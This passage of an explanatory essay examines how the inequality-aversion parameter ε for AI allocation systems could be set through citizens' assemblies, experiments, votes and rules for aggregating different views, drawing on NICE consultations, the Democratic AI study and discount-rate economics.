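None of these processes produces a value of ε. The charity's algorithm ranks organisations for each donation. In a model that adds up weighted factors, an organisation loses as many points when its recent donations rise from 2 to 4 as when they rise from 10 to 12. Under a power mean at ε = 1, an extra donation counts twice as much for an organisation with 2 as for one with 4, but only 1.2 times as much for one with 10 as for one with 12. No value of ε reproduces the additive model's pattern. An analyst could find the ε that best fits the algorithm's choices, but the participants never voted for that number and might reject it.

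The kidney weights rank candidates for one organ at a time. Some of these weights, such as the priority for former living donors, reward what a person has done, and a power mean can't represent that.

Shirali and colleagues come closest, because their two numbers are about inequality itself. But they apply to absolute gaps, whereas ε applies to ratios. If all three people in the example received another 100 units under both policies, reports of 0.3 would still select B, but a power mean would select B only if ε were above about 24.

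To get a value of ε from the people affected, a deployer would have to ask them about whole distributions. The food charity could rerun its 1,760 donations at several values of ε and show participants what each organisation would receive and how far volunteers would drive. But in the 2018 records, 103 of the 380 eligible organisations received nothing, so the score would be zero at any ε of 1 or more. The charity would have to fix this first, perhaps by counting the food that organisations get from other sources. That would change the effect of every ε, so participants should help choose the measure as well as ε.

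## Can an assembly or a public vote set it?

The food charity and the transplant network mostly consulted people connected with one service. A government could instead ask a cross-section of the public, through an assembly or a vote. Experiments suggest that people can agree on a principle for sharing income after a short discussion. But the principle they usually choose doesn't correspond to any value of ε, and groups in different countries have given ε very different values.

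### Groups that had to agree

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they had to pick a rule for distributing income without knowing what their own income would be. Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average utility, and Rawls that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested these predictions in 98 sessions with students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The basic version had four steps:

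1. Five students studied four principles and took a test on them. The principles were to maximise the average income, to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.
2. The group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average.
3. The students voted by secret ballot, and a principle won only if all five chose it.
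4. The researchers picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and paid each student one of its incomes at random. If the group couldn't agree, they picked the distribution at random too.

In some other sessions, students earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in dense sociological prose. They didn't know what the task would be when they discussed the principles, so they couldn't tell who would do well.

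Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average, seven chose to limit the gap, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. In their discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but that people needed a reason to work.

The researchers required unanimity in 83 sessions, and only seven groups failed to reach it. All seven were in Warsaw, where the organisers asked for a vote after five minutes. Polish researchers ran the Warsaw sessions as a replication while Poland still had a communist government. Nine of the 12 Warsaw groups that agreed chose the guaranteed minimum. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) similarly found that participants in an experimental democracy generally accepted stark inequality as long as everyone had a strong income floor.

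The students agreed much less about how high the minimum should be. It averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, but about $19,700 in Warsaw. An AI developer who knew only that groups in all three countries favoured a guaranteed minimum would not know which people the system should protect.

### Why a guaranteed minimum has no ε

For any one set of policies, an analyst can usually find an ε that selects the same policy as a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the minimum is 3.5 and the policies are A (9, 9 and 3), B (6 each) and C (8, 8 and 4). The minimum rule selects C, because A leaves someone below the minimum and B has a lower average than C. Any ε between 0.78 and 2 also selects C.

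If every income doubles and the minimum stays at 3.5, the lowest income under A is 6. A now meets the minimum and has the highest average, so the rule picks A. A power mean picks A only if ε is below 0.78. But doubling all incomes can't change a power mean's choice, so no single ε matches the rule's choices both before and after the doubling. Two of the Maryland groups tied their minimum to the average income, which would avoid this mismatch.

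A guaranteed minimum, like the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, gives priority only to people who would otherwise fall below it. With a minimum of 5, the rule ranks incomes of 5, 5 and 5 above incomes of 100, 100 and 4.99. A power mean gives the same ranking only if ε is above about 550. But the same rule ranks 5, 5 and 101 above 30, 30 and 50, because everyone reaches the minimum in both cases and the first has a slightly higher average. A power mean gives that ranking only if ε is below about 0.013.

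Most of the student groups therefore rejected both ends of the ε scale, but their choices don't show which value in between they would have accepted, because no intermediate power mean was on their list. A deployer who wants to follow their choice should program a minimum into the system rather than convert that minimum into an ε.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues applied Rawls's idea to AI. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who had understood the task. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were really computer programs. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones.

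Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and others chose after they knew.

Participants who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helped the disadvantaged. Their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high in the second study, which would turn an even split into 72 to 28, and between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high across the first four studies. In the fifth, the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", showed only charts of the results, and found no significant effect. The description of a principle may therefore matter as much as its consequences.

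The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked the question again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest mostly abandoned that principle when they would gain by switching, whether or not they had known their field when they first chose.

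In the hotel-drinks experiment by Gates and colleagues, a veil of ignorance moved people towards the highest total. That experiment compared the veil with choosing for other people, while Weidinger and colleagues compared it with choosing when one's own position is known, so the two findings may be compatible. Hiding people's positions may make them less selfish without making them as protective of the worst off as an uninvolved judge.

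Like the student experiments, the study is limited as a guide to setting ε because participants had to choose between the largest total and help for the disadvantaged, with no option in between. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that later studies offer mixed principles, such as a guaranteed minimum. Participants also chose alone, for a harvest bonus of at most £1.50, so the study doesn't show what they would have decided about hospital beds after a debate.

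### Voting on a rule after trying it

Voters don't need to understand a formula if they can experience its results. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for.

In their game, one player received 10 coins each round and the other three all received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player kept some coins and put the rest into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among the players. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of the imitation players' votes as possible. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they preferred.

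| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player put in | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their coins that players put in | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Trained on simulated players who maximised their own return | Mostly to the poorer players, when players started unequal | 421 of 736 | 57% |

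The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. When three players had 2 coins and one had 10, it won only 47 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split. The researchers also trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund. Of 244 new players, 62 per cent preferred the learned rule to these referees.

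The learned rule depends on what each player contributed, so no value of ε can reproduce it. But a deployer could use the same kind of vote to compare policies trained at different values of ε, provided people can safely try each one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related uses of machine learning in auctions and tax policy.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They think the problem is less severe when the system shares out wealth, because disadvantaged people usually outnumber advantaged ones. They suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities in other settings.

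The richer player in their game also had some protection that other minorities lack. When the last rule in the table neglected this player, they soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. The person on 3 under policy A has nothing similar to withhold, so the two people on 9 lose nothing by outvoting her. The researchers also found that the best predictor of a vote was how much a rule had paid the voter relative to their starting coins, so these votes are better evidence of what people gained than of what they considered fair.

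The votes had little power even within the game, because they only set the odds that each rule would apply in the four final rounds. Koster and colleagues say they don't support "AI government" and see their method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could adopt or reject.

### What citizens told NICE

A public body has asked citizens a question close to the choice of ε. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for. It set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, chosen to reflect the population of England and Wales, because it believed its experts had no special right to impose their social values.

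In June 2006, NICE asked its Citizens Council to choose between two strategies. The first would concentrate on improving everyone's health, even at the risk of widening the gap between social groups. The second would concentrate on the most disadvantaged, even if that did little for the population as a whole. *Report on NICE Citizens Council Meeting* (Watts, 2006) recounts that 26 members spent three days questioning experts, who disagreed with one another. Fifteen then voted for the second strategy, ten voted for the first, and one couldn't decide. Many of the 15 attached conditions, for instance that nobody should lose access to care.

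The vote was not binding. According to *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health*, the institute's decisions ultimately rest on the values its Board endorses, and the council is only one influence on those values. When the council returned to the conflict between efficiency and fairness in 2014, it settled on a number of values rather than a single rule (NICE, 2014).

NICE held another public dialogue in late 2021, with 28 people in four online workshops. Most of them supported reducing health inequality even if total health improved less (NICE, 2022). But they didn't want NICE always to put total health first, which rules out ε = 0, or always to put equality first, which rules out ε = infinity. A value such as 3, which would weigh the gains and losses in each case, is still possible, though their wish for case-by-case judgement suggests they might have disliked any formula.

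NICE has since considered using a number for inequality aversion and decided against it. It measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. In its *Support document* (2025), NICE tells companies not to apply inequality-aversion weights to QALYs. Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025) quotes a letter by Sreeram Ramagopalan, who reports that NICE doesn't consider the evidence for such weights robust enough.

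NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) says that committees may still, in exceptional cases, accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment that reduces inequality, or require a lower one for a treatment that increases it. Such a decision can imply a value of ε. Suppose a committee would normally pay up to £20,000 per QALY but accepts £24,000 for a drug that helps only poorer patients. It has given their health a weight of 1.2. If those patients can expect 70 years of good health and other people 77, that weight corresponds to an ε of about 1.9. Another committee might allow £22,000 for the same drug, which corresponds to an ε of about 1, and neither would have to state its value.

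NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) reports that by July 2026 companies had submitted analyses of this kind for two drugs on which committees had published their views. One committee accepted that a cervical cancer drug could reduce inequality and said it could take this into account. The other concluded that a drug for biliary tract cancer would make a negligible difference.

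Neither the citizens NICE consulted nor the groups in the experiments chose a value of ε. The citizens came closest, but NICE never asked them for a number.

### From a principle to a number

A vote for a principle is compatible with very different values of ε. The 2006 question described a strategy that might have "only a modest impact" on overall health, and members had to imagine what that meant. Suppose poorer and richer people are equally numerous. One programme would give them 61 and 73 years of good health on average, and another 62 and 71. The second has a slightly lower total, so a power mean ranks it higher only if ε is above about 4.4. If the second gave them 63 and 71 years instead, the totals would be equal, and a power mean would rank it higher for any ε above 0. Two members could vote for the same strategy with these different cases in mind.

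To get a number, the organisers have to ask members about numbers. They could start with policies A and B and change B after each answer:

1. Would you choose A (9, 9 and 3) or B (6 each)? A member who chooses B has an ε above 1.28.
2. Would you still choose B if it gave everyone only 5.4? A member who now prefers A has an ε below 2.
3. What if B gave everyone 5.7? A member who chooses B has an ε above about 1.64, and one who chooses A has an ε below it.

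Three answers narrow the range to 1.28–1.64 or 1.64–2, without anyone having to see the formula. Further questions could narrow it more, but people's answers will probably become less reliable as the options become more alike.

The organisers should also check whether an ε describes what each member wants, which they could do by doubling every income and repeating the first question. Someone who wants to guarantee a minimum of 5 would choose B at first, then A once doubling has raised its lowest income to 6. If many members switch like this, the assembly wants a minimum, and fitting an ε to their answers would misrepresent them.

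Members may also endorse one priority in principle and apply another in practice. On the first day of the 2006 meeting, they divided credits among seven health programmes, such as drug education and smoke alarms for council houses. Only five said they had been trying to reduce inequality, and most had backed whatever they thought would give the best overall results. The later talks and debates may have changed their minds, or some members may have supported a principle they didn't apply to concrete choices. An assembly on ε should therefore show members what their chosen value would lead to in real cases and let them revise it.

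### Objections to leaving it to the public

Many people would misunderstand the question in a quick public vote. In the first three studies by Weidinger and colleagues, between 13 and 21 per cent of participants failed a short comprehension test on just two principles. The researchers could leave them out of the analysis, but a government can't disqualify voters. An assembly has more time to explain. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested their students on the principles and retested them where necessary. Experts aren't an easy alternative. They disagreed in front of NICE's council too, and knowing how a treatment works doesn't settle how much priority the worst off should have.

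The organisers' wording is harder to guard against, because it can affect people who fully understand the question. NICE's original question included the phrase "trying to narrow the gap". Nine members thought this implied taking resources away from better-off people, and at least three said the wording would affect their vote. NICE changed the question at their request, so an assembly that can challenge its organisers has some protection, but voters can't change a printed ballot paper. Organisers could also give different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the assembly and publish any difference in the answers. Later summaries need the same care. NICE's 2022 report, for example, calls the vote of 15 to 10 a "stalemate".

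The answer also depends on whom the organisers ask. In *Do NHS clinicians and members of the public share the same views*, researchers gave a questionnaire about life expectancy in the highest and lowest social classes to 271 members of the public and 220 clinicians. The public was willing to give up more total health than the clinicians were for a more equal distribution. An assembly made up mostly of health professionals would therefore probably choose a lower ε than one drawn from the public.

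When people all over the world use a model, an assembly in one country can't claim to speak for users in another, and a global assembly might agree on a principle but disagree about the number, as the students in Warsaw and North America did. For allocations within one country, the developer can avoid this problem by leaving ε adjustable, so that each authority can consult its own population. For allocations that cross borders, such as dividing disaster relief between countries, the governments or relief agencies responsible would have to agree on one value, and the developer would have no better claim than they do to set it.

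An assembly also has no authority of its own. Its members may resemble the population, but the population didn't elect them, and a claimant could reasonably ask why 26 strangers should decide how much her losses count. A ministry with authority over the allocation could lend the assembly some of it by committing in advance to choose a value within the range the members recommend. A legislature or a referendum could also approve the value after the assembly had worked through the consequences, which would combine the assembly's time for discussion with the wider public's right to decide.

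A private developer has no authority to decide for a hospital's patients, so it can't give that authority to an assembly it convenes. The assembly may help the developer choose a better ε, but it can't entitle the developer to make the decision for those patients.

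## How can different answers be combined into one value?

An assembly that asks each member for a number will usually get different answers. Suppose three people with the authority to set ε, none of whom will live under the result, want 0.5, 1 and 4. If they use the median, ε is 1 and the system picks policy A (9, 9 and 3). If they use the mean, ε is 1.83 and the system picks policy B (6 each), although two of the three prefer A.

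Real answers can produce the same conflict. In their 2026 Treasury review, Freeman and Groom cite a survey in which Drupp and colleagues asked economists to recommend an elasticity of marginal utility. The mean answer was about 1.35 and the median was 1. If a system used these figures as ε for incomes, it would select B with the mean and A with the median.

### Which numbers to average

The mean also depends on how people express their views. Instead of naming ε, each person could say how much a unit should count for someone with half of a reference income, if it counts as 1 for someone with the reference income. Or each person could say how much of a transfer may be lost when the giver has twice the recipient's income. These answers describe the same three views, but their averages imply different values of ε.

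| What the three people average | Their answers | Average | Implied ε | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε itself | 0.5, 1, 4 | 1.83 | 1.83 | B |
| Weight of someone with half the reference income | 1.41, 2, 16 | 6.47 | 2.69 | B |
| Weight of someone with twice the reference income | 0.71, 0.5, 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.24 | A |
| Acceptable loss in a transfer | 29%, 50%, 94% | 58% | 1.24 | A |

Averaging the weights given to poorer people gives the most influence to whoever is most averse to inequality, because a weight of 16 is much larger than 1.41 or 2. Averaging the weights given to richer people, or the acceptable losses, gives more influence to whoever is least averse. No fact about the three people makes one of these scales correct, so an organiser who picks one is making a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

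The average weights don't correspond to a single ε. The implied ε is 3.52 for someone with a tenth of the reference income and 0.86 for someone with ten times the reference income. The median avoids this problem because the middle answer stays in the middle whichever scale the three people use. It implies an ε of 1.

### Why the median wins a vote

The median also wins a majority vote against any other value if preferences are single-peaked. This means that each person has a favourite value and, on either side of it, likes values less the further away they are. If someone proposes raising ε above the median, the person at the median and everyone below her will vote against it, and together they are a majority. A proposal to lower ε fails for the same reason. In the example, 1 beats 1.83 by two votes to one.

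The median is also hard to manipulate. The person who wants 4 gains nothing by reporting 100, because the middle answer is still 1. She can move the median only by reporting a number below 1, which would lower it. With the mean, reporting 100 would raise ε to 33.8. People who want a low value have less room to exaggerate under the mean if the organisers rule out negative numbers. Even if the other two people reported 0 while she reported 4, the mean would be 1.33 and the system would still choose B.

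The median resists exaggeration, but it also does not reflect how far each person's answer is from it. If 51 members of an assembly want 0.5 and 49 want 4, the median is 0.5.

### When a vote on ε can go wrong

The single-peaked condition can fail even though ε is a number, because people care about ε for the policies it selects. Suppose the system has to choose between policy A and a new policy D, which gives three people 14, 4 and 4. D has a higher total and a higher lowest income, but the middle person gets more under A. At ε = 0.5, D scores 6.66 and A scores 6.64. At ε = 1, A is ahead by 6.24 to 6.07, and at ε = 4, D is ahead by 4.56 to 4.22.

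The person who wants ε = 4 therefore prefers ε = 0.5 to ε = 1, although 1 is closer to her favourite, so her preferences are not single-peaked. If the three people adopt the median, the system picks A, but two of them think D is better.

Self-interested voting can cause a worse problem. Suppose the voters are the recipients, and each wants the parameter value that gives her the most. The system can choose policy B or one of two new policies, E and F.

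| ε | Policy selected | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | E | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | F | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In a vote between 0.5 and 1, the first and second people choose 0.5, so it wins. Between 1 and 4, the first and third choose 1. Between 4 and 0.5, the second and third choose 4. Every value loses to another, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result.

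Adding a second issue can also produce cycles. For example, if people vote on both ε and how much extra weight to give a particular group, there may be no combination that beats all the others.

### Voting on policies

The three people could avoid some of these problems by voting directly on policies. They would then choose D over A, as most of them prefer. They could also express views that no value of ε represents, such as support for a guaranteed minimum.

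If the options are A, B and C (8, 8 and 4), each person scores them as follows.

| Policy | Score at ε = 0.5 | Score at ε = 1 | Score at ε = 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.64 | 6.24 | 4.22 | 5.70 |
| B | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| C | 6.51 | 6.35 | 5.36 | 6.07 |

Each policy is one person's favourite, so a ballot that counts only first choices ends in a three-way tie. But C beats both A and B head-to-head, each by two votes to one. The organisers therefore need a ballot that compares the policies in pairs.

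A vote on policies works for a few large decisions, such as choosing from a portfolio of trained policies, but it isn't practical for a system that makes thousands of allocations a week. Voters would have to decide a sample of cases and let an analyst infer a rule for the rest, which has all the difficulties of estimating ε from past choices.

### Averaging the welfare functions

Another method, shown in the last column of the table, is to combine the three people's scores instead of their values of ε. C wins with an average of 6.07. But this combined rule isn't a power mean, because no single ε produces both A's average and C's. A power mean would give A its 5.70 at an ε of about 1.63, and C its 6.07 at an ε of about 1.79. A developer who needs a single ε can't get one from this method, though she could program the average itself.

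The average also depends on the scale. The scores in the table are equally-distributed-equivalent incomes, so one unit of income for everybody counts the same in each person's view. Each person could instead use her own ε to convert incomes into utilities, scaled so that an extra unit at some reference income counts as 1 for all of them. If the reference income is 3, A's combined advantage for the two people who prefer it to B is 1.68, B's advantage for the person who wants an ε of 4 is 0.70, and A wins. If the reference income is 6, the figures are 2.59 and 11.2, and B wins, although nobody has changed her mind about ε or about any policy.

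An official who is unsure which value is right and weights each by its probability has the same problem. If she thought the three values equally likely, she would choose C on the scores in the table, but her ranking of A and B would again depend on the scale. She could avoid comparing scales by acting on the value she thinks most likely, but then the other values would have no effect, however badly her choice scored under them.

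Treating disagreement between people as moral uncertainty also changes why it matters how many people hold each view. An official who gives a view more probability because more people hold it treats their beliefs as evidence of a moral truth. In a vote, each person counts because she has a right to a say, whether or not her opinion is evidence of what is right.

### What economists did about discount rates

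Economists have developed these methods furthest for the discount rate on future benefits, which they disagree about at least as much as they do about ε. Lowering the rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent makes a pound in 100 years' time worth about 50 times as much today.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, combined the discount rates that 2,160 economists recommended for judging climate projects, which ranged from −3 to 27 per cent. He calculated what a future pound would be worth today at each rate, then averaged those present values rather than the rates. If one expert recommends 1 per cent and another 7 per cent, a pound in 100 years is worth about 37p today at the first rate and 0.1p at the second. The average is about 18.5p, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 per cent. For a pound next year, the same method gives about 4 per cent.

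The combined rate falls with time because the expert with the high rate soon treats the future as worth almost nothing, so the expert with the low rate determines the average. Weitzman's method is named after the gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, because the economists' answers resembled it. Applied to his survey, it gives a rate of 4 per cent for one year and 1.27 per cent for 400 years.

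Averaging the weights of richer people uses the same mathematics, with the income ratio in place of time, so the implied ε fell from 1.24 at twice the reference income to 0.86 at ten times. The larger the ratio, the more the result depends on the person with the lowest ε.

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, apply a related method to pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that favours benefits simply because they come sooner. They consider this an ethical choice on which reasonable people differ, and say economists should therefore represent the range of views rather than impose their own. Nicholas Stern recommended 0.1 per cent and William Nordhaus 1.5 per cent. If both views count equally and ε is 1, Heal and Millner's formula gives a combined rate of 0.8 per cent today, which falls to about 0.38 per cent after a century and continues towards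 Stern's figure.

Heal and Millner justify this as an efficient bargain, in which impatient people consume more early on and patient people consume more later. It is harder to see what people who disagree about ε could trade, unless they took turns getting their way on different cases. Heal and Millner also assume that everyone has the same elasticity of marginal utility. They see no objection in principle to letting it vary, but the combined rate then has no simple formula.

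*Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) finds an advantage in voting over averaging. It models a series of committees that each decide how much of a public asset to use up now. A committee that averages its members' views wants later committees to be more patient than they will be, because each one starts the compromise afresh. All of them end up with a plan they consider wasteful. If each committee votes instead, the result is the median member's preferred plan. Millner and Heal prove that, in their model, a majority always prefers this plan to the outcome of averaging, however the averaging committee weights its members. In some cases, voting also does better by the averaging committee's own standard.

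They also had to choose how to scale the members' views. Using a survey of experts, they made each view count equally when consumption never changes. With ε = 1, averaging then leads to the same behaviour as a pure time preference of 1.15 per cent, while voting gives 0.53 per cent. Without that scaling, their formula for equally weighted members gives a rate of almost zero, because some experts recommended rates very close to zero.

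### Facts and values

Whether any of these averages makes sense depends on why people disagree. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. He asked economists what real interest rate they thought should be used, so some may have given an ethical judgement about future generations and others a forecast of market returns.

If the answers were ethical judgements, surveying more economists would measure the disagreement better but wouldn't reduce it. In that case, some theoretical arguments support Weitzman's method, gamma discounting, though Freeman and Groom call its use contentious and note that several plausible voting rules would lead to the median instead. If the answers were forecasts, each additional expert would add some information, and the errors would partly cancel out. Even if the survey held only as much information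 as 12 independent forecasts, the discount rate for 400 years would be 72 per cent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 per cent under gamma discounting. The estimated damage from a tonne of carbon emissions differs by a factor of three between the two readings.

Answers about ε for incomes also mix factual and moral judgments. The three people who want 0.5, 1 and 4 might give the worse off no moral priority and disagree only about the fact of how quickly money becomes less useful as income rises. The person who wants 4 should then lower her answer if good evidence shows that this happens more slowly than she thought. Or they might agree that well-being grows with the square root of income and disagree about morality. Their values of ε for well-being would then be 0, 1 and 7, and evidence about the usefulness of money could not settle their disagreement.

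People also disagree about how far measurement can settle this question. Heal and Millner regard the elasticity as more open to measurement than pure time preference. In the 2026 review, Freeman and Groom describe British estimates ranging from about 1.3 to 2.2, based on taxes, saving, insurance and life satisfaction. Statistical pooling, which treats such estimates as imperfect measurements of one number, gave 1.53. But Freeman and Groom chose 1.25, partly because some methods measure how people treat their own risks and savings.

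An authority should therefore ask one question about what money does for people and another about moral priority. It can weight answers to the first by the quality of the evidence and give specialists more influence. It should combine answers to the second by a method that gives people an equal say.

### Acting only where people agree

Some choices don't require a single ε. If everyone accepts that ε lies between 1.4 and 4, the system can pick B over A, because B ranks higher throughout that range.

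A test called generalised Lorenz dominance can identify policies that are best at every ε from 0 upwards. It compares running totals of income, added one person at a time from poorest to richest. (The original Lorenz test compares shares of the total instead.) A policy dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once. The running totals are 3, 12 and 21 for A, 6, 12 and 18 for B, and 4, 12 and 20 for C. B starts ahead of A but finishes behind, so neither dominates the other. But a policy that gave the three people 6, 7 and 8 would have totals of 6, 13 and 21 and would dominate A, B and C, so looking for such a policy is a better use of time than arguing about ε.

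Without dominance, the authority has to check values throughout the agreed range, not just at its ends. D beats A at 0.5 and at 4 but loses at 1, so an official who tested only 0.5 and 4 would wrongly report that D was better across the whole range.

People may accept values other than the one they prefer. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) found that more than three quarters of experts considered the median discount rate of 2 per cent acceptable, though they preferred different rates. An assembly's organisers could likewise ask each member which values of ε she could accept, as well as which one she prefers.

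However, the method often gives no answer. With a range of 0.5 to 4, it can't choose between A and B, but the system still has to act. If the system keeps the existing policy whenever people disagree, disagreement favors whoever benefits from that policy. For example, if the three recipients already live under A, the person on 3 stays at 3. One member who insists on an extreme value can also widen the range until the method settles almost nothing.

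### Who chooses the combining rule?

The three people who want 0.5, 1 and 4 could also disagree about how to combine their answers. The people who want 0.5 and 1 have a reason to support the median, which selects A, while the person who wants 4 has a reason to support the mean, which selects B. If they vote on the method, the median wins by two to one, and the person who wants 4 loses again. She could object to choosing the method by majority vote, but the three would then have to settle how else to choose it.

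Millner and Heal describe majority voting as "self-stable" compared with averaging, because a majority vote between the two methods always selects voting, while averaging often fails the equivalent test. Self-stability is an advantage for an institution that has to last, but it doesn't answer the dissatisfied minority, since a majority can be expected to support a rule that always favours it.

The people also cannot choose the voting rule by asking which one produces the most welfare, because that depends on ε. Armstrong and Mattei study rules that give options points according to their place in each voter's ranking. With many voters and certain assumptions about their utilities, the best rule approaches plurality, which counts only first places, as ε becomes very negative, and veto, which elects the option with the fewest last places, as ε rises towards infinity.

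If the recipients of A, B and C vote out of self-interest, plurality voting elects A, because two people get 9 under it. Veto voting elects C, because nobody ranks it last, and the poorest person then gets 4 instead of 3. An organiser can therefore include or exclude some concern for the worst off by choosing the voting rule, even before ε is discussed.

Armstrong and Mattei prove that one rule is best at every ε among those that give each option a chance of winning proportional to its points. This rule draws one voter at random and adopts her favourite. The proof assumes that voters' utilities are independent and that no option has an advantage in advance. Like the random draw that pooled training resembles, the rule gives a minority a chance of winning proportional to its size, so B would have a one-in-three chance against A. But in the simulations, these random rules produced much less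 welfare than the best non-random rules. The authority would also have to keep each draw for a fixed period, since a new draw for each household would treat identical cases differently.

Proving a procedure fair cannot end the regress, because any proof relies on a standard that somebody could reject. A procedure can still settle the dispute in practice if people already accept the authority behind it, such as a legislature acting under a constitution. They may accept that authority for reasons unrelated to ε and still think the value is wrong.

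The procedure can be easier to accept if the combining rule, like ε itself, is fixed in advance, because it is then harder for people to choose the median or the mean to get the policy they want. The authority can also set a floor for the worst off in advance, which the later vote can't remove. People would have to agree on that floor too, but they may find it easier to agree that nobody should fall below 4 than on how much every gain should count.

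The person who wants a value of 4 may still lose every vote. The authority should publish the spread of answers along with the chosen value, to show how many people disagreed and by how much. It should also let her side reopen the question on a fixed date. If the same people lose at each review and also receive the least, the authority has a reason to reconsider the combining rule as well as the value.
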